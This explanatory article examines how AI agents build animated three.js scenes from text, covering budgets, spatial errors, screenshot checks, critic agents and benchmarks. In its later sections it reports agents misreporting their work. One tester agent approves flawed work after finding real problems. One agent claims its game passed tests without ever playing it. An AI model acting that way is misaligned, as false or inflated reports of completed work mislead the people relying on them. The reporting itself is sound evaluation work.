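|---|---|---|---|
| Pelican, Claude Sonnet 5.5 | about 5,700 | $0.06 | $10 |
| Pelican, Gemini 4 Carbon | about 20,300 | $0.20 | $10 |
| Karpathy's scene, Claude Opus 5 | up to 1 million | about $10 | $10 |
| Alpine valley, Claude Fable 5 | about 500,000 | about $25 | $50 |
| 3D game, Claude Opus 5 | 690 million | $423 | $0.61 |
| Cycling race, Claude Opus 5 | 1.2 billion | $863 | $0.72 |

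The 3D game used 690 times as many tokens as Karpathy's budget but cost only 42 times as much. Its average price of $0.61 per million tokens is barely above the $0.50 that Anthropic charges for cached input, so nearly all of those tokens must have been cached input that the model was rereading. At list prices, output can account for at most about 3 million of the 690 million. The alpine valley averaged $50 per million, exactly the price of Fable 5 output, so Deedy probably counted only the output or priced everything as output. Kobsik mentions a Minecraft clone that used 25 million tokens but gives no price or breakdown, so that number is hard to interpret.

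Money is therefore a better measure of these projects than tokens. For the price of one scene like Karpathy's, a tester could get about 170 pelican drawings from Sonnet 5.5, enough to give every model dozens of attempts. When a test costs $10, people are more likely to run it once and post the result.

The price has since fallen. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 5.5* lists the newer model at $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens, so a million tokens in the same mix would cost $8. The price of cached input fell further, to $0.20 per million tokens, which would cut the cost of rereading in the 100-step example from $24.75 to $9.90.

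### Giving every model the same budget

A budget limits how many times a model can look at its scene and fix what is wrong. If one model gets a million tokens and another gets 25 million, the second may produce the better scene just because it had more chances to correct itself. The harness also affects how well a model can correct its work. A model that can open a browser may catch a window floating in midair, which it couldn't see if it could only write files. Some harnesses also expand a short request into a detailed plan or send parts of the job to extra copies of the model. A comparison between two models in two harnesses can't separate the effect of the model from the effect of the harness.

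Equal budgets can mean equal tokens or equal money. Willison's Python file came to 44,014 tokens with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 56,118 with Opus 4.7, so the newer tokenizer produces 28% more tokens for the same code. With models from different companies, the same number of tokens may cover quite different amounts of work. The drawback of equal money is that some models get fewer tokens, since $10 buys half as many from Fable 5 as from Opus 5. Equal money is fairer for deciding which model to pay for. To find out which model is more capable, a tester should set a budget large enough that none of them runs out, and report how much each one used.

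Writing "you have one million tokens" in the prompt doesn't enforce a limit, since the model has no running count of the tokens it has used. Anthropic's task budgets give Claude a running countdown so that it can pace itself and finish neatly. But the countdown is advisory, and Claude may overrun it in the middle of an action. The only token limit Anthropic enforces applies to each request separately, and it cuts off any answer that reaches it. Task budgets also don't work in Claude Code, so if Karpathy used it, he must have set the million-token budget some other way.

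When a test compares models from different companies, the harness has to enforce the budget. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* describes a dollar limit that stops the loop once total spending reaches it, including spending on any extra copies of the model. Docker's agent software has a similar limit, but its counter resets to zero after a restart. If a run crashes partway through and the tester restarts it, that model could get nearly twice the budget without the tester noticing.

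If the money runs out while the model is rewriting a file, the scene may not load. A tester can make this less likely by telling every model the limit at the start and asking it to save a working version after each improvement. The tester should then judge the last version that loads.

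## How a paragraph becomes geometry and motion

Three.js has commands for drawing a sphere or a box, but not a hobbit or a birthday party. The model has to turn the passage into shapes, positions and times, all written as numbers or formulas. The passage about Odile Marr and her two lanterns is short enough to serve as an example. The code and measurements here are illustrations, and Karpathy's scene may do the same things differently.

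### From sentences to shapes

The model has to determine which things move or change, such as Odile, the lanterns and the heron, and which stay still, such as the gate and the mud. The passage gives almost no measurements, so the model has to use its own knowledge or guess to set details like the height of the stairs and how steeply a startled heron climbs. Kobsik makes the same point about the Opus 5 demos, where a prompt doesn't explain how a snowboard slides over snow and the model has to supply that knowledge.

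In *Building a Vaporwave scene with Three.js*, Heckel describes a three.js object as a geometry, which is its shape, and a material, which determines how its surface looks. The geometry is a set of points and the flat triangles between them. Heckel's landscape starts as a flat rectangle with 24 divisions along each side, giving it 625 points and 1,152 triangles. A formula can then lift the points by different amounts to make hills, or by just a few centimetres to make rippled mud. Round objects are also made of triangles, which are small enough to look smooth.

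For most things the model can combine ready-made spheres, boxes and cylinders, as in Willison's guard dog. For the heron's neck, it can choose four or five points along an S-shaped curve and have three.js wrap a tube around the curve. Even one moving cube takes about 35 lines of code in the introductory three.js example, though much of that is setup that a scene needs only once.

### Placing things in (x, y, z)

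In three.js, x usually runs to the right, y up and z towards the viewer. A view is hard to picture from coordinates alone, as a puzzle from the discussion of Karpathy's post shows. A viewer at (−2, 3, 5) looks in the direction (2, 1, −1). A lantern is at (4, 5, −8) and a flying heron is at (6, 4, 3). Which is nearer to the viewer?

Subtracting the viewer's position from each object's position gives the route to it:

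```
lantern: (4, 5, -8) - (-2, 3, 5) = (6, 2, -13)
heron:   (6, 4,  3) - (-2, 3, 5) = (8, 1,  -2)
```

The next step is to find each object's depth, which is its distance along the viewer's line of sight. Multiplying the matching coordinates of the route and the viewing direction and adding the results gives their dot product. Dividing that by the direction's length, √(2² + 1² + 1²) or about 2.449, gives the depth.

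```
lantern: (6x2 + 2x1 + (-13)x(-1)) / 2.449 = 27 / 2.449 = 11.0
heron:   (8x2 + 1x1 +  (-2)x(-1)) / 2.449 = 19 / 2.449 =  7.8
```

The heron is nearer, at a straight-line distance of about 8.3, compared with 14.5 for the lantern. Dividing depth by distance gives the cosine of each object's angle from the line of sight. The angles are about 40 degrees for the lantern and 21 for the heron.

At 40 degrees, the lantern may be out of the picture. With three.js's default vertical field of view of 50 degrees, it falls just inside the left edge of a widescreen window but out of view in a squarer window or on an upright phone.

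Three.js does this kind of arithmetic for every point each time it draws the scene. But the model has to choose the coordinates beforehand, and it gets no error message if the lantern ends up outside the frame.

### How a window comes to float

Programmers avoid some of this difficulty by attaching objects to one another. In three.js, one object can be the parent of another. The child's coordinates are measured relative to the parent, so the child moves and turns with it. If the white lantern is a child of Odile's hand, it swings as she walks. The green lantern also starts as a child of her hand, but it has to become a child of the gate when she hangs it up. If the model's code doesn't make that change, the lantern moves with her across the mud.

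Windows need the same treatment. Suppose the house is a dome with a radius of 3 units, centred on the ground at (8, 0, −5). This code adds a round window to the front:

```
const house = new THREE.Group();
house.position.set(8, 0, -5);
scene.add(house);

const pane = new THREE.Mesh(
  new THREE.CircleGeometry(0.4, 24),
  new THREE.MeshStandardMaterial({ color: 0xffdd88 })
);
pane.position.set(0, 1.5, 2.6);
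pane.rotation.x = -Math.PI / 6;
house.add(pane);
```

The window's position, (0, 1.5, 2.6), is 3 units from the centre of the house, so the window lies on the surface of the dome. The rotation tilts it back by 30 degrees to match the slope, since otherwise its lower edge would sink into the turf. Adding the two positions puts the window at (8, 1.5, −2.4) in the scene as a whole. Small changes to this code leave it in midair:

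| Mistake | Position in the scene | Gap between window and dome |
|---|---|---|
| The last line adds the window to the scene instead of the house | (0, 1.5, 2.6) | 8.1 units |
| The model gives the window its position in the scene but still makes it a child of the house, so the house's position counts twice | (16, 1.5, −7.4) | 5.5 units |
| The model slides the window 2 units sideways, as if the wall were flat | (10, 1.5, −2.4) | 0.6 units |
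| The model later shrinks the dome to a radius of 2 and leaves the window alone | (8, 1.5, −2.4) | 1 unit |

Any of these four mistakes would produce the floating windows that viewers noticed in Karpathy's scene, and the program would still run normally. The recording alone doesn't show which one happened, though treating a curved wall as flat is an easy mistake to make.

The camera can also hide such a mistake, so a model that checks its work from one angle can easily miss it. After the dome shrinks, someone looking at the house from straight in front still sees the window against the turf, because the gap runs along the line of sight. *VoxProg* (2026), a study of placing objects in 3D, describes how a single view can make an object look properly supported when it isn't touching anything. The failures in *BlenderWorld* (2026) include a reclining person who hovers above a lawn. In another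 scene, two people inspect a soybean field in the view the model submitted but disappear when the camera moves to the side.

### Light, camera and timing

Odile's scene takes place before dawn, so it needs a little light from the sky and much more from the lanterns. Neural Pixel Games' *Three.js*, a visual guide to the library, describes a hemisphere light, which sends one colour down from the sky and another up from the ground. It takes little computation but casts no shadows. Each lantern needs a light that shines in every direction. Its shadows take a lot of computation because three.js has to work them out six times, once for each side of an imaginary cube. A glowing surface in three.js doesn't light up anything around it, so when Odile puts out the white lantern, the model has to switch off the light and darken the glass separately.

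The camera needs a position and a direction for every moment of the scene. For example, it should point at the boat when the heron takes off, and it mustn't pass through the salt works on its way to that view. By default, three.js draws only the outward-facing side of a surface, so the walls of a simple building are invisible from inside.

For the animation, the model writes a function that three.js runs before each redraw. It uses the time since the start to calculate where everything should be. If the heron flies from (6, 0, 3) to (18, 12, −9) between 26 and 32 seconds, it is halfway there at 29 seconds, at (12, 6, −3). Moving the heron a fixed distance at each redraw is simpler, but then it flies twice as fast on a screen that redraws 120 times a second as on one that redraws 60 times. Events can also happen out of order, with the heron leaving before the bell has finished ringing.

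### Knowledge of space, or practice with three.js?

People who discussed Karpathy's post disagreed about what the result shows. Some thought it showed only that Opus 5 can write three.js code. One recalled that nearly all the first-day demos of Claude Fable 5 had used three.js, and suspected that Anthropic had trained the model for it and then asked people to show it off. The demos are weak evidence for that, since three.js scenes run in a browser and are easy to share. Models certainly have plenty of three.js code to learn from. *WorldCoder-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of three.js programs, attributes the library's dominance in this kind of work partly to its "vast public corpus". Training on good examples probably still matters, too. *3DCodeBench* (2026), which tested 12 models on writing code for 3D objects, concluded that they need more high-quality examples of such code.

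Others replied that a literary paragraph contains no coordinates, so the model must know a great deal about objects, including what "behind" and "inside" mean for solid things, how big a door is compared with a person, and how things fall. The sceptics reasonably answered that a programmer places each object relative to another instead of keeping the whole scene in mind, and that putting a flower "beside the rock" may take no more spatial understanding than finding an item "in the array" (a list in a program). Parent objects make this easier still, because the model can deal with one small offset at a time. But even a small offset can require some geometry. To move a window sideways on a dome, for example, the model has to allow for the curve of the wall.

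The two explanations overlap, because a model could have learned about space by practising three.js. It is more useful to test whether the model can build the scene without that library. A tester could give it the same passage and ask for the scene in Blender, a free 3D modelling and animation program that can be controlled with Python. Blender's vertical axis is z instead of y, so a model that kept treating y as vertical would lay the salt works on its side. Asking for raw meshes would be a harder test, because the model would have to list every point and triangle itself, without ready-made spheres or parent objects.

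Blender also has a lot of public code, so an invented library with a page of instructions would be a cleaner test. Any model will do somewhat worse with unfamiliar tools. To allow for this, the tester could also set an ordinary programming task with an equally unfamiliar library. If quality dropped much more for the 3D scene than for the ordinary program, that would suggest the model had been relying on practice with three.js.

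Newer models than the one Karpathy used have produced striking work outside three.js. TMTPost's *从Vibe Video到Vibe World，Claude、GPT与视频模型争当“造物主”？* (2026) describes an animated pelican on a bicycle that Claude Fable 5.2 built in Blender with about 4,800 lines of Python. The bird's legs, the wheels and the chain move together. For the same user, the model then wrote its own rendering program to animate a flock of about 40,000 birds. But a 3D-printing hobbyist complained in August that Anthropic's best models misjudged whether an object would fit on the printer and needed several attempts to design a slotted tray. People choose which examples to post, so a few successes and failures don't show how well the models do in general.

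### What researchers have measured

*3DCodeEdit* (2026) offers better evidence because it separates working code from correct shapes. The researchers collected 108 Blender programs that each build an object, such as an armchair, and wrote 2,592 instructions for changing them. A model received a program and an instruction and returned a new version in one attempt, without seeing a picture. Another model used a checklist to compare images of the object before and after the edit. The edit succeeded only if the first model had made every requested change and left the rest alone.

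| Model | Programs that ran | Edits that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 99.3% | 69.9% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 96.1% | 69.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 98.8% | 53.7% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 94.3% | 44.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 91.6% | 20.7% |

The Claude models differ by less than 8 points in how often their code runs, but by almost 50 points in how often the edit succeeds. Using the same software throughout, Opus 5.5 succeeded at 96.5% of edits that changed a single measurement, such as making a backrest taller, but only 58.6% of those that rearranged how three or more parts fit together. Some of that drop must come from the harder edits having more to get wrong, and some failures have nothing to do with space. But the researchers found that as models improve, fewer of their failures come from misread instructions or broken code, and more come from code that runs but builds the wrong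 shape.

*RIFT* (2026), which asked agents to rebuild interactive worlds for robot simulators, reached a similar conclusion. For the best agents, the main obstacle had become 3D geometry and physics rather than getting the code to run.

These results suggest that models have learned more than three.js, since they also write Blender programs that nearly always run. They also show that knowing a library well doesn't guarantee good spatial ability, but that ability is improving quickly. On a smaller set of the same editing tasks, the best success rate rose from 9.0% for models released in November 2024 to 40.1% in March 2026 and 67.6% six months later.

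*ReWorldBench* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested directly for errors like the floating window. In one of its three tasks, the model received finished objects, the shell of a room or outdoor space, and a picture of the target scene. It set only each object's position and orientation, so it couldn't lose points for badly made objects. The researchers then used Blender to check for objects that floated, passed through one another or were attached in the wrong place.

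Claude Opus 5.5 did best, with 87.7 out of 100 for matching the layout but only 67.6 for physical soundness. All eight models scored lower on physical soundness than on layout, though the two scores use different checks, so the size of the gap is only a rough guide. The models made familiar mistakes, placing objects roughly where they belonged but facing the wrong way or without proper support. They were also poor at finding and fixing faults that the researchers had planted in finished scenes. Opus 5.5 scored 61.5 on this task, and no other model scored above 40. Some models put a floating chair back on its support but left another object stuck inside its neighbour.

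Moving parts are harder still. *Frontier3DBench* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on 145 tasks, from single objects in Blender to small open worlds in Unreal Engine, a professional game engine. GPT-6.1 Sol came first with 66.0 out of 100, and Opus 5.5 scored 62.3. In the open worlds, individual mechanisms averaged 83 points, but the score for keeping moving parts clear of one another averaged only 21, so a door that opens properly may still swing through the wall beside it.

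Lin and colleagues also found that every model did better at building a scene from a written description than at matching a picture. Opus 5.5 scored 73.3 with a description and 54.4 with a photograph. This is partly because a picture fixes details that a description leaves open, so there is more to get wrong. Karpathy's test is the easier kind, because many different houses would fit Tolkien's sentence.

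Two benchmarks use three.js itself. WorldCoder-Bench has 2,026 tasks and checks each program by reading its internal variables while it runs. The best of nine models, GPT-5.4, passed 27.8% of the weighted checks on the hardest 205 tasks. But these models are older than Opus 5, and the most common faults weren't spatial. Among 596 programs that failed every check on how the scene should respond to an action, the researchers attributed 43% of the failures mainly to variables with the wrong names or formats and 41% to controls that didn't properly affect the scene.

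*WorldBench* (Bakshi, 2026) is the closest of these benchmarks to Karpathy's request. Models must build a floating island out of blocks, with ten regions, moving water and changing seasons. The prompt is about 2,000 words, but it describes the layout only through relations, such as a forest in front of the mountains and a volcano away from the desert, which the model has to turn into a map. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest total of the five models, 210.8 out of 280, but scored only 15 out of 20 for placing the regions. One of its faults was putting the highlands lower than the jungle. Grok 4.7 scored 18 for placement, but the three-point difference means little because Bakshi generated only one island per model and used another model to read the layouts from the code.

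Omissions were a bigger problem than misplaced objects. Nearly half the points that models lost on the island's contents and movement were for things that Bakshi's judge couldn't find in either the code or the pictures. The jungle was among the hardest regions for every model, and the open grassland was the easiest. None of the five models got credit for the bees, though the fluttering cubes in Karpathy's scene may have been an attempt at them.

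## How the model checks its own scene with screenshots

During Karpathy's run, Opus 5 could look at its scene and correct it while still working, whereas most benchmarks grade a finished scene. It had to use screenshots because it can't take in video.

### From code to picture and back

The model writes some code, opens the scene in a browser, takes a screenshot and reads it as an image. If it finds a fault, it edits the code and looks again. In the first of Willison's two raccoon games, Claude Fable 5 did this with Playwright, a tool that lets a script operate a browser. For the scene with Odile Marr and her lanterns, the script could be as short as this:

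```
await page.goto(sceneAddress);
for (let t = 0; t < 90; t += 3) {
  await page.evaluate(t => showSceneAt(t), t);
  await page.screenshot({ path: `still-${t}.png` });
}
```

The model would have to write its own function, `showSceneAt`, to draw the scene as it should look at a given second. The script then saves one still for every three seconds of a 90-second scene. Taking screenshots while the animation plays is simpler, but a test browser may draw so slowly that the still meant for second 27 shows a different moment.

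*Operation Blackout*, the web page of a three.js shooter built by a team of agents, describes a more careful version. Its script moves the game forward step by step, so every run produces the same pictures. It also checks for the error message a broken program displays, so nobody grades a crash as an ugly scene. If the camera is inside a wall, the script reports a failure instead of taking the picture.

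Screenshots can also miss faults that appear only on certain devices. Fable's raccoon game came out at twice its proper size on real phones, which use several physical pixels for each web page pixel. Fable's desktop tests used one for one, so it found the mistake only through further testing.

### What 30 stills can miss

Karpathy blamed the mistakes in his scene on the model's reliance on screenshots. A model that checks its work this way can miss parts of the scene, and 新智元 compares Opus 5 to the blind men in the old story who each feel one part of an elephant.

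At 30 frames a second, a 90-second scene has 2,700 frames, and the script above captures 30 of them, one every three seconds. If the white lantern jumps out of Odile's hand for half a second at a random moment, the chance of catching it is 0.5 divided by 3, or one in six. With six separate faults of that length, the model would catch one on average, and about a third of the time it would catch none. Running the same script again doesn't help, because it takes the same 30 pictures. Moving every still by a second and a half on the second run would raise the chance of catching each fault to one in three across both runs.

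More stills cost more tokens. Anthropic's usual rule of thumb for Claude is to multiply an image's width by its height in pixels and divide by 750, so a still of 1,280 by 720 pixels comes to about 1,230 tokens. If Opus 5 counts images the same way, one pass through the scene costs this much at its input price:

| Stills | Time between stills | Chance of catching a half-second fault | Tokens | Cost |
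|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 3 seconds | 17% | 37,000 | $0.18 |
| 90 | 1 second | 50% | 111,000 | $0.55 |
| 180 | half a second | 100% | 221,000 | $1.11 |
| 2,700 | one frame | 100% | 3.3 million | $16.59 |

Looking at every frame once would take more than three times Karpathy's whole budget of a million tokens. The model also needs to look again after every round of changes, and even with only 180 stills, about four and a half passes would use up the budget and leave nothing for writing code.

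Some faults don't show in any single still. The heron in Odile's scene flies away between 26 and 32 seconds, so it appears in the stills at 27 and 30 seconds. If the model has attached the body the wrong way round, the bird flies tail first. Each still shows a heron in the air, as described in the passage, so the model has to compare the two to see that the bird is flying backwards. The wings are harder to check. If they beat twice a second, they complete exactly six beats between stills and appear in the same position each time, just as they would if they were stuck.

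Other faults appear only when someone uses the controls. *LLM Racing Games* gives a typical complaint from a player, that the steering is backwards when driving forward but correct when reversing. In Fable's raccoon game, the star rating on the winning screen spread invisibly over the whole page and blocked every tap on the button for the next level. No picture would show this fault, but an automated playthrough exposed it.

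Sampling is a weaker explanation for the floating windows in Karpathy's scene, because a window that hangs in the air throughout appears in every screenshot of that part of the house. Either the camera angle hid the gap each time, or Opus 5 had a screenshot that showed the fault and didn't correct it. In the second case, the reliance on screenshots is only part of the explanation.

### Faults that survive a look

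A fault can remain in the scene because no screenshot captured it, because the model didn't detect it in the screenshot, or because the model detected it but didn't try to fix it. Taking more screenshots helps only with the first problem.

In Willison's second raccoon game, the model clearly missed a visual bug. *Moonlight & Mayhem (Raccoon Heist by Codex + GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra)* (Willison, 2026) describes how he gave the prompt from the Fable game to Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, in a mode that relies heavily on extra agents. He thought the result was much better. The player rescues two other raccoons in a museum, and the three stand on top of one another to steal a golden sardine. But each raccoon had a black, spherical eyeball about four times the size of its body floating over its head.

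Codex reviewed screenshots during the work but missed the raccoons' faulty eyes. The main character's eyeball should have been visible in nearly every screenshot, unless Codex broke the eyes after its last look. Codex fixed the fault easily once Willison asked why the raccoons had huge black spheres on them and typed "Fix it". The budget wasn't especially tight. The session took 52 minutes and would have cost $23.28 at list prices, more than twice Karpathy's $10. It used 148,000 output tokens, 700,700 new input tokens and 32.5 million cached ones.

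Fable, by contrast, had noticed that its raccoon was invisible on a narrow screen. The reason for the difference may be that a model checks a picture only for the things that should be in it. That check would catch a missing raccoon but not a giant eyeball above a visible one. Two games by two different models can't establish this, but it would still be sensible to ask the model whether the picture contains anything that shouldn't be there, as well as whether anything is missing.

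A model may not be able to tell what a screenshot means, even if it looks carefully. When Fable tested its guard dog, the screenshot showed the raccoon overlapping the dog and a message that the guard had caught it. The guard might really have reached the raccoon first, or the game might have displayed the wrong message. According to Fable's notes, the message now depends on who catches the raccoon, so Fable may have noticed and fixed the problem.

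The best account of models noticing faults and leaving them is an Anthropic engineer's post about agents that build whole applications. The engineer had one agent test what another had built. In early runs, the tester found real problems, then talked itself into deciding they weren't a big deal and approved the work. Agents judged their own work even more generously, praising results that a person would find obviously mediocre. The post describes Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, so the newer Opus 5 that Karpathy used may be stricter.

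Some of the mistakes in agents' games must come from the programming or from careless testing, not poor vision, because they also appear in text games, which the model can read in full. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, had Claude Opus 4.6 recreate two card games, *Slay the Spire* and *Balatro*, for a text-only screen. It picked them partly because most of what a player needs to know is text. The results were mostly playable but somewhat broken.

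### Checking by calculation

A program can find many faults without any picture, because the scene's code already contains the position of everything in it. The dome in the earlier example has a radius of 3 units, so each window should be 3 units from its centre:

```
const gap = Math.abs(pane.distanceTo(domeCentre) - 3);
if (gap > 0.05) console.log("window is off the wall by", gap);
```

Here `pane` is the window's position in the whole scene. For the window that slid sideways to (10, 1.5, −2.4), the distance is 3.6 and the test reports a gap of 0.6 units, regardless of the camera angle. The same kind of test can run on all 2,700 frames and return one line of text, so it avoids the sampling problem with almost no extra work. A test for a heron flying backwards would compare the direction of the beak with the direction of travel in each frame.

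Fable used a test like this for its guard dog, which is supposed to smell the raccoon from up to 12 units away. The script put the raccoon 6 units from the dog, waited two seconds, and printed both animals' positions and the game's state. Three seconds later it printed the dog's position and the game's state again, then took one screenshot.

But the model has to choose what to test. If it wrongly treats the wall as flat, its test probably will too, and the floating window will pass. The model is also unlikely to test for a fault it hasn't seen before, such as giant eyeballs. A tester can address this by writing some checks from the passage before the run, such as whether the green lantern ends up on the gate. To run them on any model's scene, the tester would have to tell the models beforehand what to name the lantern and the gate.

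*Operation Blackout* also uses a program to score each frame on twelve signs of amateur work, including large areas without texture, jagged edges and shadows with no detail. The developer set the pass marks so that frames judged good by eye passed and those judged bad failed.

One measure wrongly failed five test scenes at once for garish colour, although they looked muted. It used a common formula for saturation, which subtracts a pixel's weakest colour value from its strongest and divides by the strongest. A nearly black pixel with red, green and blue values of 4, 2 and 2 gets a saturation of 50%, the same as a bright pink one with 204, 102 and 102. Deep shadows therefore counted as strong colour. The measure now gives dark pixels less weight. Even a corrected measure of this kind wouldn't catch a floating window, because the window can still have excellent texture and smooth edges.

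### Shumer's shooter and its critic

Another remedy is to have a separate agent criticise the work. The best-known example is the first-person shooter that started the fashion for games made with Opus 5. Matt Shumer, an AI investor, posted a video of it and put the prompt on the code-sharing site GitHub under the name Claude-of-Duty. According to 新智元, the prompt has only three paragraphs and contains no program design or list of files:

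1. The game must match *Call of Duty*, with every frame at the level of a big-budget release, from the textures to the physics.
2. Opus 5 must start extra agents, give each one a single task and keep them all repeating the work without limit.
3. Another agent must act as critic and send back anything below that level, until the result amazes every agent.

新智元 calls the method the Gauntlet Loop. In each round, the critic compares the work with the real game and identifies the biggest gap, which the agents work on next. Using a very good game for comparison is meant to keep the agents from stopping too early. The agents went through the write-and-look loop many times, although people have called the shooter a one-shot game because Shumer wrote a single prompt.

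The critics weren't easily impressed. Enterprise DNA's *“Claude of Duty” one-shot FPS demo gets a skeptical reality check* reports blind comparisons with footage from *Call of Duty*, in which the shooter scored between 3.6 and 5.05 out of ten. Every critic could tell which was the real game, and the word "amateur" came up often. Enterprise DNA calls them independent reviewers, but they were probably the critic agents that Shumer's own prompt had set up. In that case, the game never reached the standard in the prompt. The article gives only the range of scores, so it doesn't show how much the critic improved the game from round to round. (The $423 game in 新智元's report appears to be a different one.)

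It is still a good sign when a critic gives low marks. An agent asked whether a scene looks good can always talk itself into approving, as Anthropic's tester did. If it is asked instead which of two pictures comes from the real game, there is a right answer, and it has to look for differences to find it.

This method would be hard to use for Karpathy's scene, because there is no correct picture of Tolkien's opening paragraph. A still from Jackson's film could serve as a reference, but the test would then measure how well the model copies the film. A list of requirements taken from the passage is a better standard. The critic should get that list and the screenshots but not the builder's description of the scene, since a confident description could bias its judgment of the screenshots.

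An Anthropic engineer compared an agent working alone with a team that included a critic. Both used Opus 4.5 to build a program for making simple 2D games. The lone agent's version looked fine at first, but when the engineer started a game, the characters didn't respond to the controls. In the team's version, the game worked, although the character sank into a platform and one wall was too high to jump.

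The critic's contribution is hard to isolate, because the team also had a planning agent that turned the one-sentence request into a list of 16 features. The team's run also cost more than 20 times as much as the run it was compared with, and there was only one run of each kind. But according to the logs, the critic found specific faults by clicking through the program, and it had 27 things to check in one stage alone. It became this thorough only after the engineer spent several rounds reading its reports and rewriting its instructions where it had been too lenient. The engineer found this easier than making an agent critical of its own work.

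With the newer Opus 4.6, the critic was no longer worth its cost on tasks that the model could handle alone, but it still helped with harder ones. In one run, which cost $124 and took about four hours, the team built a music program. The critic found that the program's record button switched on and off without recording anything, a fault that a screenshot would not have shown.

More rounds didn't always improve the work. In the engineer's web page design experiments, which ran for 5 to 15 rounds, a middle version was sometimes better than the last. A tester who judges only the final scene may therefore miss the model's best work.

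### Watching and playing

A cheap way to show a model movement is to put several successive frames on one sheet. Sixteen frames fit on a sheet of 1,280 by 720 pixels if each is a quarter of its normal width and height. At two frames a second, the whole 90-second scene needs 12 sheets, which would use about 15,000 tokens and cost about 7 cents. That is less than half the price of the 30 separate stills, and it would capture every fault that lasts half a second. But shrinking the frames loses detail. A lantern 40 pixels wide in the full picture becomes 10 pixels wide, which may be too small to show whether it is lit. A model could use the sheets to find suspicious moments and then take full-size stills of those.

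Video input does much the same thing automatically. Google's Gemini models have accepted video since 2024, but the early versions sampled only one frame a second by default, so they would catch a half-second fault half the time. They could also process the soundtrack and check whether Odile's bell rings three times. Claude can't process audio, as Anthropic's engineer found when the critic had to judge the music program.

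Some newer agents look at a game while a person plays it. An October post in *30 posts tagged “game-design”* (Willison, 2026) describes Spawn, an online game whose players change the world by talking to an agent called Savi. Willison asked for a smaller dragon to land beside him. Savi replied that it was doing so, then reported that it had just seen his screen and that he was already flying over the lake on the dragon's back. Seeing the screen let Savi compare what had happened with what it had said it would do. But Savi could have given that description from a single still image, so the example doesn't show that it can follow movement.

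A model can also check a game by playing it. *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, a developer's blog post about a multiplayer game with seafaring cats, describes a race between two agents with the same instructions. The agent using an Opus model reported after about 12 minutes that it had finished and that the game had passed its tests. Another agent checked the records and found that the Opus agent had read six files and never played. The agent using Fable 5 tried 31 times to join its own game, got in, sent nine chat messages and reported real bugs.

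Fable's version still had faults after playtesting. Cars drove sideways, characters got stuck inside buildings, water balloons flew in the opposite direction from where the player aimed, and the ship started on land. The balloon fault involved movement, but one careful look should have been enough to notice that the ship was in the wrong place. The developer concluded that Fable couldn't recognize such faults until someone pointed them out, and that games need automatic checks, such as whether the boat is in the water. Once someone reported a fault, Fable could fix it and confirm the repair with a screenshot.

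An agent that plays well may also miss problems that people would have. Lecture slides from Stanford describe an agent that learned to cross a narrow path that left almost no room for error. When the researchers randomly changed some of its movements to imitate a less precise player, its success rate fell to nearly zero. A second agent, trained to allow for such slips, took a safer route.

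## Judging the scene and comparing models

Karpathy's run shows that Opus 5 can build an animated scene from a paragraph, because he published the code and anyone can run it. It doesn't show how often the model would succeed or whether another model would do better. A model that produced a scene this good in only 1 of 20 attempts would still have a 5% chance of producing one on its first attempt, and Karpathy didn't say how many attempts he made.

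### How much runs vary

The same agent can score very differently on the same task. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on office work in real business software, includes a task about reimbursing expenses. On the first of three runs, Alibaba's Qwen scored 0.80 and Google's Gemini 0.10. On the third, Qwen scored 0.10 and Gemini 0.70. A tester who ran each model once could have concluded that either was clearly better. Scores varied most on complex tasks that involved several applications. The researchers attributed this to small early differences that grow as the work goes on, and a two-hour run leaves plenty of time for them to grow.

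Some runs never finish. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026), which repeated many agent set-ups on four tasks, 42% of the set-ups finished in some runs but not in others. When the researchers counted the failures, differences between set-ups explained only 39.4% of the variation in scores. Averaging several runs makes a score more reliable. By the usual formula, five runs of each set-up would raise that share to 76%:

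```
(5 x 0.394) / (1 + 4 x 0.394) = 0.76
```

An agent's average score over many tasks can still vary from run to run. For *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 runs on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks. An agent's score changed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run they used, so a reported improvement of 2 or 3 points may be noise. Karpathy's test has only one task, so there are no other tasks to average out an unusually good or bad result.

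Choosing which run to show makes matters worse, as *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns. Suppose two models are equally good, and a tester runs one model five times and posts its best scene, but runs the other only once. The best of the six scenes is equally likely to be any of them, so the first model wins five times out of six. This can happen without cheating, because people naturally keep trying with the model they are excited about.

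### Vibe tests and benchmarks

Kobsik says the demos of summer 2026 lacked three things that a benchmark has: standard tasks, a rating scale, and control over how many attempts each model gets. Many tests have one or two of these. *AI Shader Comparison*, a website from December 2026, asks every model for an endless city of neo-Gothic towers in a stormy sea, written as a shader, a small program that calculates the colour of each pixel. The tester then types "Make it better". Each model gets up to four attempts, and the first working second version counts, even if it barely resembles the request.

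| Test | Fixed task | Scale | Attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karpathy's scene | Exact prompt unpublished | None | Unknown |
| The pelican | Yes | None | Usually one at each effort setting |
| *LLM Racing Games* | Yes | None | One game, with three rounds of corrections |
| *AI Shader Comparison* | Yes | Works or doesn't | First success in up to four |
| Bakshi's floating island | Yes | 280 points | One, with up to five rounds of error repair |

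The number of attempts a test allows affects what it can show. A model that writes a working shader only half the time still has a 94% chance of succeeding at least once in four attempts. The shader gallery is therefore better for comparing how the cities look than for judging how reliable the models are, though visitors can open the details of each run.

The comparisons people posted around the time of Karpathy's run were looser. A user called Chetaslua gave three models the same prompt for a ballista, a Roman siege weapon. Opus 5 put its ballista in front of a castle and gave it a full control panel. GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 both made recognizable ballistas, but with fewer working parts and much less around them. Another user had Opus 5, Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and several other models build an Airbus helicopter in three.js and showed the results side by side.

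The most systematic example in Kobsik's article comes from atomic.chat, which had four models build three physics scenes, including a tornado crossing a field and a wrecking ball hitting a block of flats. According to atomic.chat, only Opus 5 handled all three convincingly. This could easily happen by chance even if the models were equally good. If each model handles any one scene convincingly 60% of the time, it has a 22% chance of handling all three (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6), and there is a 42% chance that exactly one of the four does.

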